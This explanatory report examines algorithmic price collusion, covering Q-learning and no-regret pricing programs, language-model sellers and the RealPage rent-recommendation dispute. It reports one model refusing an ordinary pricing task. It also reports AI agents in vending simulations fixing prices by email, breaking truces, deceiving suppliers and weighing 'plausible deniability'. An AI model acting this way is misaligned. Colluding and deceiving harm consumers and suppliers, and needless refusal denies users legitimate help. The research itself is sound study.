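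In the experiment, each participant programmed a repricer and played five matches of 50 periods, each against another participant's program. Participants could not change their repricer during a match. Some also saw a warning about price wars, could ask a chatbot for advice, or could choose from ready-made strategies. Most of these additions raised prices, and prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made strategy that copies the rival. Participants who saw these additions mainly started at higher prices and picked more lenient rules, and prices then stayed roughly constant within a match. The software was equally capable in every version, so the differences came from what the designers chose to show or offer participants. That supports the institutional view, although laboratory participants may follow a suggestion more readily than experienced sellers.

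A badly chosen simple rule can also produce absurd prices. Brown and MacKay recount that two Amazon sellers of the same book used software that multiplied the other's price by a fixed number, 0.9983 for one seller and 1.270589 for the other. Each round of updates raised the price by about 27%. Starting from $20, the price would take about 59 rounds to reach the nearly $24 million at which the book was eventually listed. No one was buying at that price, so the sellers can't have been colluding in any useful sense.

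### High prices without threats

Matching keeps prices high because B expects A to follow a price cut. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high without such a threat, so a regulator's ban on software that reacts to rivals' price cuts could fail.

They study markets in which one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which contains no threats. Hartline explains that such an algorithm eventually earns, on average, almost as much as it would have earned by always charging the single price that proved best in hindsight. A second seller then chooses its own pricing policy, which may simply be to draw each price at random with fixed odds, whatever the first seller does.

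Suppose two sellers have no costs, and buyers will pay up to 100 and buy from the cheaper seller. The first seller sets its price with a learning program. The second charges 45 half of the time and 100 the other half. The program would earn 44 a period by charging 44 and winning every sale, but an average of 49.5 by charging 99 and winning half of them, so it learns to charge 99. Buyers then pay 45 in half of the periods and 99 in the other half, an average of 72, although competition would drive the price close to zero. The second seller earns an average of 22.5 a period. If it always charged 45, the program would undercut it every time and it would earn nothing.

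Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices end up high when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. In their numerical results, the price is at least about 74% of what a monopolist would charge. Both sellers share the gains, so neither has a strong reason to change its approach.

Not every combination of simple programs raises prices. The same researchers prove that, in a market where the cheaper seller takes every sale, prices converge to the competitive level if both sellers use common no-regret methods. The high prices in these results arise because one seller learns while the other commits. Buyers pay more whether or not this counts as collusion, which is debatable because neither seller disciplines the other.

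Software can be simpler still if it ignores rivals and estimates demand only from the seller's own prices and sales. The previous section showed how two sellers using this method could arrive at 50 by mistake if their prices always move together. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* tests how reliably this mistake occurs. Its sellers re-estimate demand after every period, charge the price that looks most profitable, and vary it slightly at random to keep learning.

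In simulations of 10,000 periods in which random price variation shrank over time, two such sellers ended near the competitive price, near the joint-profit price or somewhere in between, depending on chance. If the sellers keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices converge to the competitive level. These experiments give each seller evidence about how its own price affects its sales when the other's price does not move with it.

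A seller that tracks its rivals' prices learns the true demand and earns more than one that ignores them. Sellers therefore have an incentive to start tracking, and if all of them do, prices become competitive. This makes ignoring rivals' prices a much less dependable way to keep prices high than matching them, because under matching, better information only makes B more certain that undercutting would be unprofitable. But the argument assumes that sellers compare the two approaches and switch, which could take a long time in a market where everyone has been earning good profits.

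### Whether more sellers make the problem hard

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, such as both sellers charging 33.3 in the worked example. Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to find one in any game, not just in pricing. Hartline notes that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do so within a reasonable time for every two-player game that is played once.

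Finding an equilibrium is easier when the game repeats. Michael Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2003 that a program can quickly find one in any two-player game that repeats indefinitely. Roughly, the program calculates how much each player can be sure of earning even if the other tries to minimize it, looks for a pattern of play that gives both more, and adds a threat to punish either player for departing from it. Collusion between two sellers has the same structure, so in this formal sense it is computationally easy.

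The result does not extend to larger groups. In 2008 Christian Borgs and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium in repeated games with three or more players is, in general, as hard as finding one in games played only once. One difficulty is that two players may have to punish a third together, and it is hard to compute the harshest punishment they can deliver. This might suggest that collusion among many sellers needs powerful computers, or is impossible even with them.

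But a proof of this kind concerns the hardest games anyone could construct, and pricing games are much simpler. Suppose any number of sellers compete, and each sells 100 − 2 × its own price + the average of its rivals' prices. The competitive price is still 33.3, the joint-profit price is 50, and the best undercut gains 312.5. If all the sellers return to 33.3 after an undercut, they still need a δ of only 0.53 to keep the price at 50. They don't have to find the harshest possible punishment, because returning to the competitive price is harsh enough, and they can calculate that price with a few lines of algebra, however many sellers there are.

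The tables that Q-learning programs use grow quickly with the number of sellers. With four sellers, each program's table holds 759,375 numbers, which still take up only about six megabytes. With ten sellers, each table would hold about 8.6 trillion numbers, and trying each entry once at one price a minute would take more than 16 million years. The tables grow this fast because the programs are designed to record every rival's price separately. A program that tracked only its own price and the lowest rival price would again need 3,375 numbers, however many sellers there were. Commercial repricers that react only to whether the seller holds the Buy Box already simplify the problem in this way.

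Matching can also keep prices high when there are many sellers, provided that enough of them do it. If every rival copies the lowest price, a seller that undercuts again faces demand of 100 − its own price, so no seller wants to undercut a price of 50. If only half of the rivals copy it and the others leave their prices alone, the highest price that no seller wants to undercut is 40, and if a third do, it is 37.5. A seller that joins the matchers helps all of them, but it may prefer to let the others do the matching. Extra processing power does not solve that problem, but a supplier might, by persuading many competitors to use the same setting.

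## Whether stronger models collude more, and what their designers contribute

The designers of a pricing program must choose how fast it learns, how often it experiments and how much weight it gives future profit. If prices rise only at settings that competitors would have to choose together, people are colluding through the software. If collusion instead comes from the software's capability, prices should rise at ordinary settings too, and rise further as programs improve.

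### Settings that rivals would choose separately

Carissimo and colleagues treat the choice of settings as a game between two designers whose Q-learning programs sell the same product. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 6, and there are no costs. Total sales are 6 minus the lower price, and the cheaper seller makes all of them. Each program observes only its rival's last price. Each designer picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount rate from ten options each, which makes 1,000 combinations per designer and a million pairings. The researchers ran every pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds and scored each designer by average profit over the whole run, including the rounds spent learning.

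There was only one pairing in which neither designer could earn more by changing just their own program's settings. Both programs have a learning rate of 0.12, choose a random price 28% of the time and value a dollar of profit in the next round at 22 cents now. Their prices fluctuate, and their profits are only slightly above the competitive level.

That discount rate almost rules out collusion by itself. If both programs charge 3, which maximises their joint profit, each earns 4.5 a round. A program that cuts its price to 2 earns 8 in that round, then 2.5 a round if both fall back to the competitive price of 1. Holding at 3 pays only if δ is at least 0.64. The constant experimenting also makes collusion harder. In nearly half of all rounds at least one program picks a price at random, so its rival can't tell whether a price cut is an attempt to steal customers or an experiment.

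Some pairings earn the designers more, but they are lopsided. Typically the program that earns more is short-sighted, learns slowly and experiments little, while the other is patient, learns fast and experiments a lot. At least one designer in such a pairing could gain by changing settings, so the pairing would not last without some understanding between the designers. Carissimo and colleagues call this "algorithm orchestration" and want regulators to target it.

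Their result depends on how they score the designers. When they counted only what the programs had learned by the end, the discount rate that designers would choose separately rose from 0.22 to 0.99, easily patient enough for collusion. Carissimo and colleagues reply that ignoring profits during learning makes sense only if the programs train together, which already suggests coordination. But a firm can train its program in a simulation, where experimenting loses it no real profits, without contacting a rival. The search also kept exploration constant in all 1,000 combinations, whereas the founding experiment produced steady high prices with exploration that shrank over time.

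Competitors might also end up with the same settings without agreeing to. The search used about 4,630 days of computer time, which the researchers finished in a week by running many simulations at once. An online shop is unlikely to repeat that, and will probably keep the settings its software came with. If its rival bought the same product, the two shops run identical settings, as the two programs did in the founding experiment, where prices were high at every combination tested. Carissimo and colleagues point out that online platforms increasingly give their sellers pricing programs, and that a platform has an interest in programs that don't compete hard. When a platform supplies the program, one designer picks the settings for everyone who uses it, which looks more like a hub-and-spoke arrangement than like machines learning to collude.

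### Whether the programs learned to collude at all

Other critics question how the programs learn. Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that whether prices end up competitive can depend on whether a program also learns what its other prices would have earned.

Sellers A and B from the earlier example show why this matters. Suppose they can charge only 40 or 50, and their programs have no memory and ignore future profit. Each program estimates that a price of 50 earns 2,500 and a price of 40 earns 2,700, because undercutting has been profitable before. Both charge 40 and earn 2,400, so their estimates for 40 fall. Once these drop below 2,500, both programs return to 50, because their estimates for 50 haven't changed. A program that also calculated the profit from charging 50 against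 a rival at 40 would get 2,000 and stay at 40.

Conjeaud and colleagues show that this cycle depends on the programs updating together. If A updates alone, it moves to 50 while B is still at 40, earns 2,000 and lowers its price again. In one test, two such programs updated simultaneously 100,000 times and kept returning to high prices. When they updated at separate random moments instead, they settled into charging the low price most of the time. Sellers have reasons to avoid updating together, and Repricer, a software supplier, advises its clients to schedule their most aggressive price changes for hours when competitors are not changing theirs.

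Programs that remember the rival's price, like those in the founding experiment, are harder to dismiss. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute these programs' high prices to too little exploration, because a program that has rarely tried undercutting may never learn that it is profitable. Too little exploration can't be the whole explanation, since in about half of the founding experiment's sessions neither program could have earned more by changing its own strategy.

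Epivent and Lambin (2024) note that Q-learning programs punish price increases as well as price cuts, even after settling on prices below the competitive level. Retaliation after a forced price cut is the main evidence that these programs collude. But if a program retaliates against any unexpected price change, its reaction to a cut doesn't show that it has learned to defend a high price. Still, retaliation that makes undercutting unprofitable will deter it, whatever the reason for the retaliation.

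Carissimo and colleagues report that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that high prices fall to competitive levels when programs meet opponents they did not train with. Prices dropped similarly in the founding experiment, but there the programs kept learning and prices soon recovered. A firm that trains its program privately and then switches off the learning should therefore expect little collusion.

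The most damaging criticism of the capability view is that better programs may collude less. Abada and colleagues (2024) note that more advanced learning algorithms earn more than Q-learning and do not collude. Frick's faster program also colluded much less than Q-learning. If this holds generally, Q-learning raises prices partly because it is crude, and better software would lower them.

### Written instructions instead of settings

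A language model is a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and follows written instructions, called a prompt. It can set a price without practice, so it avoids the main obstacle to using Q-learning in a real shop. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models collude.

Five models were first tested in a market without competitors. OpenAI's GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs. No other model found it in any run, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 twice refused the task because its advice might "take advantage of consumers". So a model needs some ability before the question of collusion arises.

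Fish and colleagues then put two copies of GPT-4 into the market from the founding experiment, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each copy received its unit cost, a price ceiling, the prices from the last 100 periods along with its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. Neither copy was given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a program, and the two could not communicate.

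All the prompts told the model to put long-run profit first and to explore different pricing strategies. One version, the profit prompt, also warned against actions "which undermine profitability". Another, the volume prompt, added a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods. With the volume prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the sellers earned about 55% of the possible profit gain. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the joint-profit price, and profits came close to the maximum.

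The volume prompt's reminder that undercutting typically sells more gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh copies of the model whether this was true, the copies answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either prompt. The wording changed what the model concentrated on, and its notes mentioned avoiding a price war more often with the profit prompt. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early period and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change.

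Changing a prompt's wording is also an unreliable way to lower prices. Impatient sellers should find it harder to collude, so Fish and colleagues added a sentence to the volume prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The model's notes became 1.8 times as likely to contain concerns about price wars, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future even while playing it down.

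### Changing the model and keeping the prompt

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released two years after their first runs began. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit gain about 43%, although the median run was nearer 60%. That is well above the competitive level but below what GPT-4 achieved with the same prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also updated how the model stores its notes, but it doesn't support the idea that a stronger model colludes more.

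Comparing models of roughly equal strength leads to the same conclusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* uses the cheapest current model from each of four developers, with step-by-step reasoning set as low as possible and a shortened profit prompt. Four sellers compete for 200 periods, and each combination of models runs 20 times.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price (competitive 1.33, joint-profit 2.05) | Profit gain |
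|---|---|---|
| Four copies of Claude (Anthropic) | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four copies of Gemini (Google) | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four copies of DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four copies of GPT (OpenAI) | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The negative figure for GPT does not mean competition. Its prices mostly drifted so far above the joint-profit price that customers stopped buying.

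These results support the capability view in one respect. Four copies of Claude settled on a single high price within 10 to 15 periods, whereas Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands.

The copies started out coordinated because they had identical habits, an advantage that has little to do with intelligence. Sellers run by Claude opened at exactly 2.50 and sellers run by Gemini at exactly 3.00, in all 220 cases for each model. Sometimes the habit hurt them. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit, and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

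Threats of retaliation did not hold these prices up either. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. DeepSeek exploited this in mixed markets by pricing slightly below the others, and it collected the largest share of the profit. Gemini, which did the most to keep prices up, earned less than both DeepSeek and Claude. A more strategic model might well copy DeepSeek, which would lower prices.

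Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of model size directly in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download, and set the seller's patience by prompting the model to maximise profit over a longer or shorter horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
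| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one less than half its size | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

Pairing a large model with a smaller one left the price almost unchanged, though the two took much longer to settle on it. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Differences in strength therefore don't prevent collusion, but this result doesn't show whether two small models would price as high as two large ones. The row on data, where one seller saw less of its rival's past prices, supports part of the shared-data view. But in many markets those prices are public, so sellers don't need to pool data to get them.

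The length of the horizon mattered a great deal in this experiment, whereas the sentence about earlier profit had no effect in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, and telling a model which horizon to maximise over is a more definite instruction than telling it that earlier profit is better. Collusion also faded with five sellers, so the old rule that larger groups find it harder to collude still applies to language models.

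Very weak models seem to price lower. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) gave nine model families the same two prompts and found that commercial models mostly priced above the competitive level, while small open models mostly priced below it. Some of the small models sold below cost, which suggests they could not work out a sensible price, with or without a rival. *EconEvals* (2025) addresses this problem by scoring collusion separately from how well a model finds the best price without a rival, but its collusion results are preliminary.

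There is some evidence that skill leads people to keep prices higher. Fish and colleagues cite Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who found that managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while weaker ones overestimated the gains from undercutting and started more price wars. This difference resembles the one between a model that can't price competently and one that can, but it doesn't predict what happens when an already competent model improves.

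### Vending machines that send email

The sellers in these experiments can't talk to each other, but they can in a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

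Some models have used email to fix prices. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in early 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the later version still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors, and that it made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel, but it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never did.

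The later results make it harder still to connect collusion with business skill.

| Model | Average final balance when running alone | Conduct towards competitors in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price schemes, then broke 11 truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then sold below it |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Did not collude |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Did not collude |
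| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Did not collude |

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports the broken truces, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the minimum price. The findings on the three newest models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol earned the most of the five and won three of its four Arena games without fixing prices. All three of the newest models still deceived their suppliers, so they had not become honest in general.

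These simulations reward any tactic that makes money, and the models sometimes note that no real customer pays. Fable 5 did so when it considered skipping refunds. It also called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". The model produced its own excuse, a role that the institutional view usually assigns to people.

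Collusion by email also leaves a record, unlike silent collusion. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects messages from simulated auctions in which one model proposes that every seller ask $102 in the next round. An investigator who found such a message in a company's files would not need to test the pricing program for retaliation.

### Strength, wording and training

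The clearest evidence that capability matters is that language models can coordinate on a high price within a few dozen periods, sometimes with four sellers, without practice or communication. Earlier programs couldn't do this, and neither can models too weak to price a product on their own. Among models that can price competently, none of these comparisons shows that greater capability raises prices. Changing a sentence in GPT-4's prompt raised the sellers' profit gain from about half of the possible maximum to nearly all of it. Switching to another developer's model in the same price tier, with the same prompt, changed that share by more than 90 percentage points.

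That second difference comes from the model's developers, not from the seller or the model's strength. Developers shape a model's habits in training, often without considering pricing, and a shop that buys access to the model gets those habits too. Successive versions of Claude have colluded more, then less, within a few months. Training explains that pattern better than strength does, since the versions that colluded most were not consistently the strongest or the weakest.

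A seller can tell a model in its prompt not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) had models choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion in that experiment, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

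Prompts can also spread from one seller to another, much as default settings can. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT already offers pricing assistants, so competitors could give their models identical instructions without ever meeting. When they gave one seller the profit prompt and the other the volume prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the profit prompt charged less than it had against a copy of itself, and earned less than its rival.

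## Whether users follow the recommended price

On the institutional view, pricing software keeps prices up only if its users mostly charge what it recommends. According to *The Perils of Algorithmic Pricing* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suppliers facing lawsuits insist that their prices are only recommendations and that they don't coerce anyone. How often users follow the recommendations is therefore a central dispute, and each side has its own figure.

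### What counts as accepting

RealPage treats a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1% of it. The Department of Justice alleges that, by that measure, landlords across the country accepted 40% to 50% of the recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. But nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. On a recommended rent of $2,000, those margins are $20, $50 and $100.

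The 1% figure helps the defence because it suggests that landlords reject recommendations more often than they accept them. The government prefers the wider margins because the software can influence a landlord who accepts only part of a change. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,100 and the manager enters $2,075. The manager has accepted three quarters of the increase, but RealPage's measure counts this as a rejection. One RealPage employee thought the gap between the recommended and final rents was a better measure of the software's influence than the number of acceptances.

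The wider margins can count a rejected recommendation as followed. If the software recommends $2,040 and the manager keeps yesterday's $2,000, the manager has refused the whole increase, but the rent is still within 2.5% of the recommendation. This could happen often, because rents seldom move far in a day. RealPage's default auto-accept setting treats a daily change of up to 3% as routine.

A rent close to the recommendation also doesn't show that the software influenced it. The software works partly from the building's own leases and vacancies, and a manager who looks at the same records may arrive at a similar rent. If the software recommended 3% more than every landlord would have charged alone, a landlord who never opened the program would still be within 5% of its recommendation. The 85% figure could therefore occur whether the software has no effect or raises every rent by several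 percent.

Guests suing Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that the hotels followed Rainmaker's recommended prices roughly 90% of the time. That appears to be twice RealPage's rate, but some of the difference may come from how the rates are counted, since RealPage's rate is also above 85% if prices within 5% of the recommendation count as following it. The rate also depends on whether one counts every recommendation or only those that received a response.

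### One click or nothing

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels whose managers received price recommendations from an independent software company. Managers changed the price of a particular room for a particular date about once a month, while the software changed its recommendation four times as often. The acceptance rate was 84% when measured as the share of price changes that copied the recommendation, but only about 21% when measured as the share of recommendations that managers adopted.

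Managers could accept the recommended price with one click, but had to open other screens to enter a different one. When a recommendation had moved by more than 10% of the current price and managers changed their price, they copied the recommendation 95% of the time. Garcia and colleagues explain that busy managers ignore small changes and respond to large ones by taking the quickest option.

When managers did enter their own price, a 1% change in the recommendation was associated with a 0.72% change in the price. They had reason to discount the advice. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software exaggerated price changes, both increases and cuts, by about 20%. If the best price had risen by $10, it recommended an increase of $12. The supplier advertises its clients' revenue growth, so it wants managers to update prices more often, and they are more likely to respond to a bigger recommended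 change.

This pattern weakens the suppliers' defence, because the freedom to choose any price matters less if managers mostly either accept the recommendation with one click or do nothing. But it also gives suppliers a legitimate reason to urge managers to accept recommendations. Garcia and colleagues estimate that letting the software set prices would reduce the hotels' losses from mispricing by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. Most of that gain would come from changing prices more often, and none of it depends on rivals charging more.

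### Advice that sellers can ignore

Field data rarely show what managers would have charged without advice. Experiments can, because researchers give advice to some sellers and not to others.

In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, Hunold and Werner (2025) put 162 participants into markets of three sellers. Each seller chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10, and the seller with the lowest price sold to all 30 customers. After each round, the market had a 5% chance of closing. Some markets received no advice. In the others, a program recommended the same price to all three sellers, who could ignore it. Participants knew that the program was designed to raise their joint long-run profits.

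The stricter version of the program recommended 10, and if anyone charged something else, it recommended 1 for the next three rounds. If everyone follows this advice, undercutting is unprofitable, because charging 9 earns 270 instead of 100 but then costs 90 in each of the next three rounds. After a price cut, the softer version recommended the lowest price from the previous round, and it went back to 10 once all three sellers charged the same price. A seller who charged 9 therefore gained 170 and lost only 10 in the next round.

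The recommendations influenced sellers, who charged 0.20 to 0.57 more for each increase of 1 in the recommended price. The estimate depends partly on how the researchers adjusted for earlier prices, which also affected the recommendations. But sellers charged 3.55 less than recommended when the recommended price was 10, and 1.77 more than recommended when it was lower. They were reluctant both to hold the high price and to punish sellers who didn't.

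Strict advice left average prices about where they were without advice, and soft advice lowered them. But strict advice made prices vary more between markets. Hunold and Werner divided participants into groups of nine who played only among themselves, and average prices in these groups ranged from 1.45 to 7.96 with strict advice and from 2.62 to 4.94 without it. Under either kind of advice, markets did worse when their members were less willing to punish unfair behaviour. A software supplier could therefore raise prices in some markets even if its average effect was zero.

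The result was different when sellers chose how much to produce. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 129 participants compete in groups of three for 25 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Competitive output is 24.75 units per seller, and joint profit is highest when each produces 16.5. A program advised some participants on their most profitable output, given what their rivals had just produced. For others, it secretly subtracted 8.25 units from that figure, the difference between the competitive and joint-profit outputs. Participants saw only their own advice.

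By the final period, participants given the lowered advice were producing about 21.5 units each, according to the researchers' fitted trend. Their profits were significantly higher than those of participants without advice, partly because the unadvised participants drifted into overproduction. They produced significantly less than participants who received honest individual advice, but did not earn significantly more. Still, they restricted output without a shared signal and without knowing that the advice was biased.

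### Handing over the decision

Pricing software can also set prices itself. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, an experiment with 300 participants in markets of two sellers. The cheaper seller served all 60 customers, who would pay up to 4. Participants could use a program that had already learned to collude through Q-learning. It charged 4 as long as both sellers did, dropped to 1 if either charged anything else, and returned to 4 once both had charged 1.

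One group had no program. Another could let the program set its prices for a whole match. The last could have the program fill in a recommended price each round and was free to change it. The market price is the lower of the two sellers' prices.

| Average market price | No program | Program sets the price | Program recommends a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Fifth match | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

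People were much more willing to use a program they could override. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% and averaged 29 percentage points higher when the program only recommended prices. But people often didn't follow its recommendations. When it recommended 4, they followed it in 50% to 79% of choices, depending on the match. When it recommended 1, they charged more than that 32% to 43% of the time, which delayed the return to 4 because the program waited for both sellers to charge 1. These price wars lasted up to 21 rounds. People without a program gradually learned to keep prices high.

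When both sellers let the program set their prices, the market price was always 4. In about a third of the markets where only one seller used the program, the seller setting prices by hand undercut it, charged 1 in the next round so that the program would return to 4, and then undercut it again. This earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from charging 4 throughout. Normann and colleagues think these people wanted to beat their rival even at a cost to themselves. The program's users averaged only 21 in these markets, so they had good reason not to use it again.

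These experiments partly support the suppliers, since people don't sustain high prices just because a program recommends them. But in two of the experiments, the cheapest seller took every customer, so sellers had an unusually strong incentive to undercut each other.

| Market | Profit if all sellers comply | Profit from the best departure | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunold and Werner | 100 | 270 | 170% |
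| Normann and colleagues | 120 | 180 | 50% |
| Rebholz and colleagues | 817 | 1,089 | 33% |
| Sellers A and B | 2,500 | 2,812.5 | 12.5% |

Recommendations raised profits only in the experiment where undercutting was least tempting. Three experiments that differ in many other ways can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Apartment rentals are probably closer to sellers A and B, because tenants care about location and a landlord with ten empty apartments can't win all of a neighbour's tenants by cutting the rent. These experiments may therefore understate how far landlords would follow a high recommendation.

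### Choosing once or choosing every day

Recommendations can raise prices if users choose a strategy in advance and then can't depart from it. In the repricer experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, which had usable data from 966 participants, the average price was 3.4 with a plain dashboard and 5.3 when the dashboard recommended opening at 10 and copying the rival, with a button that filled in the rule. Participants could still build a different program, and most did, but 40% of the programs used a matching rule, compared with 8% under the plain dashboard. Nobody could override a program during a match, so each seller was tempted to undercut only once, before the match began.

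Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models fill in the dashboard instead of people. Llama 3.3, an older model, set lower prices than people using the plain dashboard. Newer models set higher prices than those people, especially when the models reasoned step by step, and one of them, GLM-5, had the highest average price in the study. Most of the models chose matching rules with high opening prices. These results support the capability view more strongly than the earlier comparisons of language models do, although the study covers only three models.

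The freedom to override a recommended price also affects what rivals can expect. Matthew Leisten's 2024 working paper, *Algorithmic competition, with humans*, contains one of the few theoretical models that allow for oversight by managers, according to Normann and colleagues. Like Brown and MacKay's work, it concerns how firmly software commits a seller to a price.

In the earlier example of coercion, B holds its price at 53 only if it trusts A not to undercut it for a one-period gain of 231. If A's manager can override the software with no effort or argument, B has no reason for that trust. If an override takes time and internal argument that A would give up more than 231 to avoid, B can count on A to leave the software's price in place. A tedious override process could therefore keep prices up by reassuring rivals as well as by restraining staff.

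For this to work, rivals have to know how closely a seller follows its software, and some landlords asked. According to the Department of Justice, Willow Bridge's director of revenue management asked a counterpart at Greystar in January 2018 how Greystar used auto-accept. The Greystar director replied with the company's standard daily and weekly limits and the days on which it used the feature, and later testified that the person at Willow Bridge was a "colleague".

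### Policing a cartel or protecting a product

Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, writes that in the most-litigated form of algorithmic collusion, the software acts as a cartel manager. A cartel manager has to notice departures from the agreed price, and every morning RealPage's advisers reviewed clients' refusals of the recommended price. But companies also review overrides when no competitor is involved.

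The online fashion retailer Zalando sets most of its prices with algorithms that its staff can override. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report on two field experiments there, covering more than 700,000 products, in *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*. In one, Zalando acted for its own benefit by blocking employees' overrides that a profit forecast had predicted would do badly.

The worked example suggests a way to tell the two motives apart. If the software recommends 50 to both sellers and A charges 37.5 instead, A gains 312.5 and B loses 625. A supplier that cared only about A's results would welcome the override, while one running a cartel would object because its two clients together lose 312.5.

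Now suppose the software recommends the competitive price of 33.3. A loses 50 if it charges either 5 more or 5 less. A supplier protecting A's results would object equally to both changes. But B gains 167 from A's increase and loses 167 from A's cut, so a cartel manager would object only to the cut. Knowing which overrides a supplier opposes is therefore more useful than knowing whether it monitors them.

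| Evidence | Policing a cartel | Protecting the product's results |
|---|---|---|
| Which overrides the supplier opposes | Price cuts, even profitable ones | Any override that loses the client money |
| What happens after an undercut | The supplier or rivals make the client pay for it | The supplier explains or retrains, and the client decides |
| Who hears about it | Competing clients | Only the client |
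| What happens to a client that keeps undercutting | The supplier threatens to drop it | The supplier tries to keep a paying customer |

The distinction fails when A and B are both clients, because A's undercutting worsens the software's results at B. A supplier that discourages undercutting only to protect those results is still doing what a cartel manager does.

### What RealPage did with refusals

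The evidence on which overrides RealPage opposed is mixed. RealPage's advisers called in a property manager's boss when they and the manager disagreed about whether a rent should go up or down, and the government's example is a rent cut. The complaint records no objection from RealPage when a landlord told a user group that it was charging more than YieldStar recommended. But RealPage also said its software curbed two bad habits in weak markets: cutting rents dramatically and holding them steady while losing tenants. A supplier that cared only about preventing cuts would have no reason to discourage landlords from holding rents steady.

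The government's account of how RealPage obtained compliance describes no punishment for undercutting. The landlord's own regional manager settled disputes over the recommended price, and some landlords reviewed refusals in-house. This counts against the cartel interpretation, because a landlord that wanted to undercut its neighbours could tell its own staff to do so. RealPage's influence would then depend on persuading landlords that undercutting was unwise.

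RealPage came close to threatening to drop clients. Its training told advisers to ask whether a client who was not ready for auto-accept was ready for revenue management at all. But when one client wanted to cancel YieldStar, an executive listed for colleagues what the client would lose, including RealPage's help in letting it "rise with the tide". The executive seems to have been thinking about how to keep the customer. Even dropping a client would not have been conclusive evidence of collusion, since in Harrington and Ortner's model a supplier threatens to cut off users who don't follow its recommended prices, yet average prices stay competitive.

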